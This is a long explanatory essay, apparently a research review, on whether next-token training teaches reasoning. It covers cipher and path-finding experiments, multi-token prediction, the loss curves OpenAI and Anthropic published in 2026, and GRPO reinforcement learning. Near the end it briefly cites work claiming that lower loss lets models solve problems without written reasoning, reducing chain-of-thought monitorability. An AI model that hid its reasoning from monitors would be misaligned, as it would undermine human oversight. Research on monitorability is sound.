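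The bias towards likely answers is better evidence that the model applies a rule unreliably than that it relies only on memorisation. When GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own", it had decoded most of the sentence correctly and got one letter wrong because "own" was more likely in context. A model that had only memorised text wouldn't get so close on a sentence it had never seen. The base-9 results after worked examples also support this interpretation.

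The difference matters for the loss gap because a model that needs a separate table for each variation of a task must see examples of every variation, while a model that learns one method for all of them can learn it from the common variations. The o1 results show that a finished model can get much of this benefit, but they don't show how much of it came from next-token training.

### People also slip on small changes

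People's reasoning depends on familiar content too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems with two possible answers. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer. In another, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, so it gets colder. People usually got the first right but often missed the second.

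Overall, people got 71% of the problems right. They got 92% right when an event had its usual effect on an object, but 79% when a small change to the story prevented that effect. Many of the language models did poorly on the same problems. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a problem again, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

GPT-5.2 got 87% right and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 90%. Both did better than the people, and their pattern of errors was less like the human one. Studdiford and Lupyan also altered the activity of individual units inside language models. The units that responded to a problem's specific content contributed more to the models' resemblance to people than those that responded to its abstract structure. The abstract units might still matter for getting the right answer, since this finding is only about resemblance.

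People's reasoning is also sensitive to content, so a difference in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar versions isn't enough to show that a model only recites. But the size and pattern of the difference matter. McCoy and colleagues expect that people would vary much less on exact tasks such as ciphers, and Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt to altered rules if they had enough time, though neither group tested this. Still, it would be surprising if someone who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 failed almost every time with a shift of 2.

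## A path-finding task that next-token training fails to teach

GPT-4 may have struggled with uncommon ciphers because it had seen so few of them. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan designed a path-finding puzzle that models fail to learn even when examples are plentiful. After training on 200,000 puzzles, the models did no better than guessing on new ones of exactly the same kind. When the training answers were written in reverse order, the models learned the puzzle almost perfectly.

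### Five arms and one decision

The puzzle is a map of numbered points with one-way links between them. Several arms lead out from a centre and never meet. The prompt lists the links in random order, then names the centre and the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to that end. The numbers change from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

Here is a small example with five arms:

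25→49, 7→62, 71→38, 7→31, 90→66, 83→25, 58→12, 7→20, 17→95, 4→90, 7→83, 31→58, 62→17, 7→4, 20→71

The centre is 7 and the named end is 49. Five links leave 7, and nothing about them indicates which one is right. It is easier to work backwards from 49, because the only link to 49 comes from 25, and the only link to 25 comes from 83, which is next to the centre. The answer is therefore 7, 83, 25, 49, and the solver has to write 83 right after 7 even though it found 83 last.

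During training, the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it, not from its own earlier guesses. This method, called teacher forcing, is standard in next-token training. In this puzzle, the correct earlier tokens give away most of the answer.

| Correct path so far | Next point | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 83 | Trace the path back from 49 |
| 7, 83 | 25 | Find the link that starts at 83 |
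| 7, 83, 25 | 49 | Find the link that starts at 25 |

The last two rows need only a simple lookup, which a network learns quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. If the model weren't given 83, predicting 25 would teach it to take one step back from 49, and it would then need only one more step to find 83. Because the model is given 83, it can use the lookup and doesn't learn to step back, so only predicting the first point could still teach it to plan.

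The first point is hard to learn by itself because a method that gets one step wrong usually gives an unrelated answer, so an almost correct method scores no better than a completely wrong one. If a network could try ten operations at each of four steps, there would be 10,000 combinations, and the loss would do little to show which ones were close. This argument is informal, but an experiment supports it. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first point, it got 18.9% right with five arms.

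### No better than guessing

They tested a small transformer trained from scratch (GPT-Mini), the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a non-transformer network that keeps a running summary of the text. The table gives the percentage of new puzzles for which each model wrote the whole path correctly.

| Arms | Points on the path, including the centre | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | Guessing an arm |
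|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 50 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 20 |
| 10 | 5 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 10 |

To check that the models were using the shortcut, the researchers gave them a random first point. The models followed the arm from that point to its end at least 96% of the time, whether or not that arm led to the named point.

Much more data doesn't solve the problem. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained small transformers on 100 million freshly generated puzzles, and they still failed on maps with only nine points.

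A perfect predictor would have zero loss on these answers, so all of a model's loss on them is loss gap. A model that gave five arms equal probability for the first point and looked up the later points would have a loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, on the first point and almost none on the others.

The puzzle also shows how the pretraining thesis can fail. A perfect predictor would have to plan, and these networks can represent the solution, but they don't learn it from next-token training.

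### Errors that compound

An older objection to next-token prediction concerns long outputs. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he gave the lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then for an answer of n tokens

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token answer would be correct 13% of the time. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and was still calling auto-regressive LLMs doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

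Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same for every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun has conceded that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

The third assumption, that later tokens never undo an earlier error, is the weakest. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model writing out its reasoning can make a mistake, notice it and correct it, so the probability of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer. Suppose a model goes off track with a probability of 1% at each token and, once off track, recovers with a probability of 10% at each token. As the text gets longer, the probability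 that the model is on track settles at 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. More recent versions of LeCun's argument still need the assumption, including the proof in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026).

A model has to learn how to recover from mistakes. Another participant in the same discussion expected models to have the most trouble with writing that doesn't show people's thinking as it happens, such as scientific papers, because it contains few examples of mistakes followed by corrections.

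The first assumption is also doubtful. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only a few key tokens carry much risk of error, and that the rest are nearly certain from context. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 have an error rate of 1% and the others have none, the whole text has a 90% chance of being correct. But this helps with very long texts only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, but the main measurement they cite is the share of tokens that are key, about 9%. With 90 key tokens in 1,000, the chance falls to 40%, and if the share stays constant, the chance keeps falling exponentially as the text gets longer.

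Compounding errors don't explain the path-finding failure, because it happens at the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first point, GPT-Mini had little trouble following the path, even when it was 40 points long. A program that detects errors and backtracks can help a model whose next steps are usually good, but on this puzzle it could do little more than try one arm after another.

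Even that may not work. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, 16 attempts at each of 50 puzzles with 25 arms. Random guessing would have solved about half of them. Before reinforcement learning on its own attempts, the model solved none because it kept favouring wrong arms.

### Writing the path backwards

The simplest remedy is to reverse the answer. If the model writes 49, 25, 83, 7, every step is a lookup, and the first point is no harder than the others. When the answer was reversed, all three models got more than 99% right with five arms. Reversal works because, like a chain of thought, it lets the model write down the intermediate steps before it needs them.

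Reversal requires knowing the right order, and some tasks don't have one. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with many acceptable answers, where the goal is to produce new ones. It compares one of these tasks to writing the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers" before choosing "shoes" and "spies", although "sneakers" comes last.

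In their version, a hidden map links each parent to several children. The model trains on examples that list two children and then their parent, and it has to produce new combinations. The easiest method is to pick a parent first and then two of its children. But during training the model is given both children before it predicts the parent, so it can identify the parent from them and never learns to start from the parent. It then has to learn which pairs of children go together. With 100 children per parent, that takes roughly 100 times as many examples as learning each child's parent.

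Putting the parent first would make this task easy. In another task, the model has to name three points that all link to one another. Each choice depends on the other two, so no order makes that task easy.

Nagarajan and colleagues scored models by the share of their outputs that were valid, new and different from one another. Training a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion weights to predict several tokens at once raised its score nearly fivefold on these two tasks. With ordinary next-token training, the model mostly repeated its training examples, but it did learn something, unlike on the path-finding puzzle. The researchers expect the gap between the two training methods to shrink with more data. Predicting several tokens at once helped a much smaller transformer little or not at all.

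### Predicting further ahead

Another remedy, teacherless training, keeps the answer in its original order but replaces the earlier points in the model's input with meaningless placeholders. The model then has to predict the whole path from the map and can't use the shortcut. Trained this way, GPT-2 Large got 99.0% right with five arms. It learned the later points before the earlier ones, as we would expect if it was working backwards from the end. But models are hard to train with this method. GPT-Mini and Mamba got 0% with five arms, and GPT-2 Large also got 0% on paths of 20 points.

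Multi-token prediction is a milder change in which the model predicts, from each position, the next token and one or more tokens after it. In the example, a model that has seen only the centre must predict both 83 and 25. Finding 25 takes one step back from 49, so the model practises this easier step, which it could skip under teacher forcing. After training, it can still write one token at a time.

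Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on maps with two arms and five points on each path. Next-token training left accuracy at 50% however many puzzles they used. Predicting one extra token raised it to 100% with 500,000 puzzles. In a simplified two-layer network, they saw that the first layer picked out the named end and the second found the point before it.

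They also tested maps that branch at every point, where knowing the previous point doesn't determine the next one. On these maps, next-token training improved with more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so it does more than block the shortcut. The benefit varied a lot between tasks. On 3-SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens ahead. On Countdown, where it must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

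Predicting a few tokens ahead isn't always enough. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens at a time still failed when the puzzle had five arms and five points per path. A model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved it perfectly. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) makes the more general point that for any fixed number of tokens, some plans will be longer.

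Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that some researchers generate new puzzles throughout training, which makes the task easier than it is with Bachmann and Nagarajan's fixed set of 200,000.

Some developers already use multi-token prediction, including DeepSeek for its V3 model. But next-token prediction is still the standard pretraining method, according to *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and Kallini, 2026). Developers may hesitate to use multi-token prediction partly because of the extra resources it needs. The paper's own method of looking further ahead adds at most 1% to the number of weights.

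### Small changes that make the puzzle learnable

Frydenlund disputes that the puzzle reveals a basic flaw in next-token prediction, because models can learn to solve it after small changes to the training examples. One change is to hide or replace some of the earlier points in the answer. Another is to sometimes ask for the path to a point partway along an arm. In the example, finding the path from 7 to 25 takes only one step back, so the model can learn to take one step back before it has to take two. Mixing arms of different lengths has a similar effect.

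With the last two changes, models learn to plan even though the shortcut is still available. Frydenlund concludes that the original puzzle is hard mainly because training on it never teaches the easier steps separately. None of the changes worked well on larger maps, however. The results refute the claim that next-token training can't teach the puzzle at all, but they don't show that it is a good way to teach planning.

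In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, only the answer counted towards the loss. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) trained transformers to predict the text of the map as well as the answer. These models learned the puzzle perfectly, although it took up to 50 million examples. Models trained only on the answers failed. Predicting the map as well is closer to real pretraining, where the model predicts the whole document. The paper can't fully explain why it helps.

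Models can also learn the task if they memorise the map. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models on the links of a single large map and on the paths to some of its ends. They then prompted the models with ends whose paths were not in the training data, without showing the map. On maps of up to 50,000 points, the models often chose the correct first point, in some cases every time.

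This is probably because the models had given points on the same arm similar internal representations, so finding the right arm takes one comparison instead of a long chain of steps. Memorising separate links can therefore make some planning easier, which storing them in a pure lookup table wouldn't do. But the evidence comes from artificial maps, and language models sometimes fail to combine facts they have memorised, as with the invented facts about Russ and Hay.

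### Does ordinary text contain the trap?

Ordinary text would cause the same failure only if an early token depended on something that comes later, and the later text was easy to predict once the early token was known. The text also couldn't show the working first or contain easier cases that teach the steps.

The earlier example of 2,021,027 and its two prime factors meets the first two conditions. The first factor is hard to predict, but once it is given, finding the second takes only a division. A model could become very good at predicting the second factor without learning anything about how to find the first.

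Addition has a milder version of the problem. People write sums from left to right, but carries move from right to left. For example, 456 + 543 is 999, while 457 + 543 is 1,000, so changing a last digit can change the first digit of the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that a small transformer needed less training to learn three-digit addition when it predicted all the digits at once, and even less when it wrote the answer backwards. Models still learn to add from ordinary text (GPT-J reached 88%), so the usual order seems to slow learning without preventing it.

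Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction is more seriously affected. In their example, Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to have been a double agent who failed on purpose. The story's writer must have planned the explanation before writing the betrayal. In training, a model predicts the explanation with the betrayal already in its context, so it can learn to explain the betrayal without learning to plan it. They predict that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then contrive explanations for them. Nobody has tested this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text. Frydenlund expects the failure to be much weaker or absent in complex tasks, but hasn't tested that either.

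A lot of text does include the working behind an answer. Textbooks give the steps of a solution before the result, and people on forums try things, fail and explain why. In one of Frydenlund's experiments, models easily learned to write the path backwards first and then forwards. But when they could list the points in any order before answering, they didn't learn to work backwards, which would have made the task easy. So the working may need to be in the training text, because a model won't necessarily learn it just from being able to write out steps before answering.

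Ordinary text also contains easier cases. Some stories have simple plots, some sums have no carries, and some numbers have small factors. This variety resembles the changes that made Frydenlund's puzzles learnable. Complete failure like that on the original puzzle is therefore probably rare in pretraining, though slow learning may be common. These problems are most likely where writers publish only the finished result, such as a proof that opens with a definition whose purpose becomes clear pages later. More such proofs would give a model more examples of these definitions, but would not show it how anyone thought of them.

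## Loss and capability at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

Most of the experiments so far used small or old models, because the companies with the strongest models kept their pretraining losses secret. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. The losses of both companies' models have fallen, and OpenAI's 2026 models have solved major open problems in mathematics. But models with nearly the same loss can have very different abilities, so it is hard to judge how much of the progress came from better prediction.

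### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November 2026. OpenAI tested every model on the same text, which was code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Because the code is private, it is unlikely to have leaked into training through the web. A model could still do better on it by memorising the public software libraries the code uses.

The losses in this table are in nats per token, as overfeed.news lists them from Pachocki's essay. The other columns are derived from these losses.

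| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

These losses are far below the 1.94 that the Chinchilla formula gives for Chinchilla, probably because code is more regular than web text. Averaging over every token also makes the improvements look small, because many tokens in code, such as closing brackets, are close to certain and no model can gain much on them. A fall of 0.15 nats in the average must therefore come from larger improvements on the less predictable tokens.

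The loss fell unevenly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, had dropped a long way by GPT-6.2, and is lower still for a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

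Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss. Anthropic's Kaplan replied that a limit on loss alone would miss too much.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI announced new results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to the model and released results on 372 of them. The model completely solved 63% of those 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took, on average, about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

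Three weeks later, OpenAI announced more results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One settled the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle to point in every direction. Another refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT (the logic problem from the previous section) must grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

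A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved, so by the definition used here, OpenAI's finished models can reason in mathematics at least some of the time. Leech and colleagues add that only 21% of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many candidates. A general proof has to cover every case, including ones the program never tried.

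It is harder to tell how new the reasoning was. A proof can combine known techniques, each of which the model may have memorised. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the problems, so outsiders can't see how the model arrived at most of the proofs.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses by model release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, a developer could cut its loss from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months, rather than the roughly three years it would take at the old rate.

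The older rate is an average over an uneven period. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which were released at most about a year apart, and then barely moved for nearly three years. The recent fall is at most about twice as fast as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so much of the sevenfold difference comes from the flat period in between. The fit also uses only about a dozen models and leaves out the internal one, so the exact slopes and date of the bend are uncertain.

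gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that public information already explains most of the jump. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The bend in METR's plot coincides with a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Having fixed its problems with pretraining, OpenAI could apply everything it had learned in the meantime and then use computing power that it had not been able to use well before. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but thinks METR should have included it, as the explanation that any other has to beat.

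AI may also have begun to speed up the research that makes better predictors. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. That forecast puts the largest effects in the future, though AI may already have helped in 2026. gw's account needs only ordinary human research and a delay, so it seems the safer explanation for now.

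Neither account attributes the whole fall to scale. As a rough guide, the formula Branwen used for GPT-3 implies that cutting the loss from OpenAI o3's 0.902 to 0.76 would take about 35 times as much computing power. That formula is based on web text and 2020 methods, so the true figure could be quite different. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against computing power, which would show how much of the fall came from better methods.

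There is some evidence on this from Anthropic. According to Faisal, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, including some that were the most capable of their time. Outsiders had assumed much larger training runs. If methods account for that much of the capability at OpenAI too, OpenAI's curve doesn't show what happens when a developer only adds weights and text.

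### Equal loss, different ability

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. To show how much reinforcement learning can add after that, Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the original index as a single scale that combines many benchmarks so that people can compare models over time.

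The table gives Kaplan's figures as Faisal and the Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), report them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

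(The two companies' losses aren't comparable with each other.)

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. The losses of GPT-4o and o1 are the same to three decimal places, as we would expect if OpenAI had built both on the same base model or on close relatives. If so, the comparison is more useful, because the models differ mainly in what OpenAI did after training the base model.

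GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss roughly indicates the least it will be able to do, but not the most, because later training may make it much more capable.

GPT-4.5 also scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss about 0.028 lower. OpenAI trained neither model to write a long chain of thought, so this pair comes closest of any in the table to isolating the effect of better prediction. The isolation isn't complete, because OpenAI had nine months between the releases to improve its post-training in other ways.

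The history of the index fits Kaplan's argument. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. At that time, OpenAI's loss was in the middle of its flat stretch.

The blogger nostalgebraist, who had doubted the fourth step of the scaling argument, writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores sped up only in late 2025, again by a factor of about two. Many people attribute the later acceleration to AI agents helping with AI research. nostalgebraist asks why the cause shouldn't be the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, made by Anthropic a year later.

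Anthropic's loss curve could help show whether better prediction or reinforcement learning made scores rise faster. The curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, including Mythos Preview. If loss fell at a steady rate through late 2025 while scores began to rise faster, better prediction would be an unlikely cause. If loss also began to fall faster at the same time, the two explanations would be hard to separate, because a better predictor may also learn more from reinforcement learning.

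### Nineteen open models

The comparisons in Kaplan's table involve only seven models from two companies. Ivanov looked for the same effect in open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. The study covers every open reasoning model with a published Epoch score and an available base model, except one that was too large for the computer. The 19 models studied have 8 billion to 1 trillion weights and came out between January 2025 and July 2026.

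Ivanov measured the loss of each base model and adjusted it for differences between tokenisers. The next step was to fit this formula:

index score of the finished model = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

where a, b and c are constants. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores. With only 19 models, some of that could come from fitting noise, but correcting for the number of constants lowers the figure only to about 89%.

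The constant c is 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), so if two base models have the same loss but the finished models came out a year apart, the formula predicts that the later one will score 6.9 points higher. Over the same period, the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. If the formula also describes what would have happened had loss stayed the same, about 52% of that progress (95% interval 35 to 75%) would have happened without any fall in loss.

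The other half is associated with lower loss, so the study gives some support to both Pachocki and Kaplan. Better prediction and better use of a given predictor each seem to account for a substantial part of the progress. Ivanov got similar results after small changes to the method. Larger changes, such as using models from only one laboratory, sometimes shifted the estimate further, but 52% stayed within the margin of error.

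The release date stands in for everything besides the base model's loss that improved over time, including reinforcement learning, better worked examples, longer chains of thought and any extra training aimed at popular benchmarks. Because later models also tend to have lower losses, a regression on 19 models can't separate the effects of loss and release date very precisely.

The models in Kaplan's table improved much faster than the 6.9 points a year in Ivanov's study. o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o and scores 22 points higher, a rate of about 24 points a year. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, the rate is about 15 points a year. Part of the difference may come from the index, since Anthropic uses its own version. Ivanov's study also covers only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump that came with the switch to them. Its figure is closer to an estimate of how fast open developers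 improved after that switch, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

### Toby Ord's objections

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls this possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out data.

A small sample alone could hardly produce a fall this large. If the per-token difference between two models' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, as assumed earlier, the average difference over only 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.005 nats. The fall from 0.902 to 0.76 is 28 times that. Tokens in the same file aren't independent, so the true error would be larger, but probably not by enough to explain the fall. The difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3, however, could easily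 be noise.

A change of tokeniser could distort the curve more. With GPT-4o, OpenAI moved from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000, and the published losses may not be adjusted for this. Suppose the new tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would then equal 0.859 per old token. Prediction would have improved noticeably between GPT-4 and GPT-4o even though the published figures hardly moved, and the bend in 2026 would be less sharp than it appears. This change couldn't explain the steep fall after GPT-5.2, but OpenAI may have changed its tokeniser again or altered the measurement in some other way.

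oaoage reports a related concern of Anthropic's, that developers can shift the loss by changing how they set up training or how they format the test text. This is mainly a problem for a limit that developers would have an incentive to get around, but it could also happen by accident.

Ord also objects to measuring the loss on code, because developers have emphasized code more in recent training. A newer model may therefore have a lower loss on code without having become better at predicting anything else. Raschka mentions adjusting the share of code in the training text as an example of the unglamorous work that may still improve pretraining. This would be another change to the mix, which would make a model better at predicting code but wouldn't help it with, say, unusual legal disputes.

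Ivanov's data is relevant to this objection but can't settle it. The study measured every base model's loss on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mix, using only material that appeared after the models' training cutoffs. The three losses correlated strongly, and the estimate of 52% was about the same whichever loss was used. So among these open models, a low loss on code usually goes with a low loss on other text.

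However, two losses can be strongly correlated and still fall at different rates. If the loss on code fell by 0.10 and the loss on web text by 0.05 with every new generation of models, the two would be perfectly correlated, but a curve based on code would make progress look twice as fast. OpenAI may also have shifted its training text towards code more than the open developers did. Ivanov's results have no bearing on Ord's first objection, because an error in OpenAI's measurements wouldn't affect anyone else's. OpenAI could answer both objections by publishing the same 13 models' losses on several kinds of text, in bits per byte.

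### Average loss and particular tasks

Scaling laws can predict the loss of a larger model fairly well, but predicting what the model will be able to do is much harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing results and found that performance on particular tasks improved predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also completely change how performance scaled.

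Multiple-choice questions illustrate one reason for this. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong answer 0.10, with the rest going to text outside the options. A later model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 0.92 nats instead of 1.20, but it picks the wrong answer. The loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, while the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

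This is compatible with Ivanov's close fit. The Epoch index combines many benchmarks, so surprises on one task tend to cancel out those on another. A base model's loss and date may therefore predict the finished model's overall score well without showing which tasks it can do.

The particular tasks matter more to the pretraining thesis than the overall score does. When OpenAI published its chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

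### How much of the gap is left

Nobody knows the entropy floor for OpenAI's code, though OpenAI presumably believes that it is below 0.70, or the company wouldn't expect models to reach that range. To see how much depends on it, take three invented floors:

| Assumed floor | Gap for GPT-3.5 | Gap at a loss of 0.76 | Share of GPT-3.5's gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 47% |
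| 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 68% |

The same improvement could therefore mean that OpenAI has closed most of the gap or less than a third of it.

Even so, the figures show that mathematics was far from the last-sliver scenario, in which the abilities people care about arrive only when the loss is almost at the floor. If OpenAI's models can reach a loss of 0.70, a model at 0.76 is still at least 0.06 nats above the floor. OpenAI's models became able to prove new theorems with that much error left, which is at least 300 times the 0.0002 nats that a complete inability to reason added in the earlier illustration.

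The scenario could still be right about other abilities. Mathematics is unusually well suited to later training because software can often check whether an answer is correct. For a skill that people seldom show in writing and that no program can check, a finished model may depend much more on what the base model learned from rare examples. OpenAI's average loss on code is little help in judging this, because a fall of 0.14 nats could come entirely from better guesses at variable names or from better predictions across millions of kinds of rare situation. OpenAI would have to report the loss on common and rare material separately to show which had improved.

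overfeed.news lists another statement by OpenAI that bears on this, which is that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce the perplexity a model achieves. One interpretation is that very few tokens in the test code are hard to predict for want of written reasoning. Another is that models are bad at turning a chain of thought into well-calibrated probabilities for the next token, which nobody normally trains them to do. Either way, the curve mainly measures what a model can do without working anything out on paper, and draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that lower base-model loss goes with more ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

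The model spent hours on each proof, so we can't conclude that the steep fall in the company's loss produced them. o3's lead over GPT-4o shows that large gains are possible with almost no change in loss. The proofs may also have needed both a better predictor and heavy reinforcement learning.

The main obstacle to using the curves as evidence about pure prediction is that the losses are for base models, while the index scores and theorems come from finished models. A direct test would give the base models from GPT-3.5 onwards the same brief instruction in how to answer questions, without rewards, and then pose the same unfamiliar problems to each. If the number of problems solved rose as the loss fell, the improvement could be attributed to prediction. The closest published comparison is still between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which differ by 0.028 nats in loss and 10 points on the index.

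## What reinforcement learning adds to a trained predictor

Developers train the strongest reasoning systems with reinforcement learning after pretraining, so these systems' success at mathematics is only indirect evidence of what prediction achieves. Prediction accounts for much of that success if reinforcement learning mostly gets a model to use reasoning it already had, and for less if reinforcement learning teaches the model new reasoning.

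### Training on problems with checkable answers

This kind of training needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code with a set of tests. Much of the open research uses a method called GRPO, which repeats this cycle:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, often 8 or 16, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
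3. The training software compares each attempt with the others on the same problem: advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.
4. It changes the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in the other attempts less likely.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect.

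In pretraining, the model is always given the correct earlier tokens. In reinforcement learning it continues from its own, so it can't use the shortcut that kept models from learning the path-finding puzzle. Its attempts can also be unlike anything in the training text. Mathematicians seldom publish their failed approaches, but a model may try an approach, detect that it fails and switch to one that works, and the reward then reinforces the whole sequence. Nobody needs to have written out a solution, because the program only has to check whether the answer is right.

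*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness of this method. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight, so it usually learns nothing from the hard problems it most needs to learn from.

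### Giving the base model more attempts

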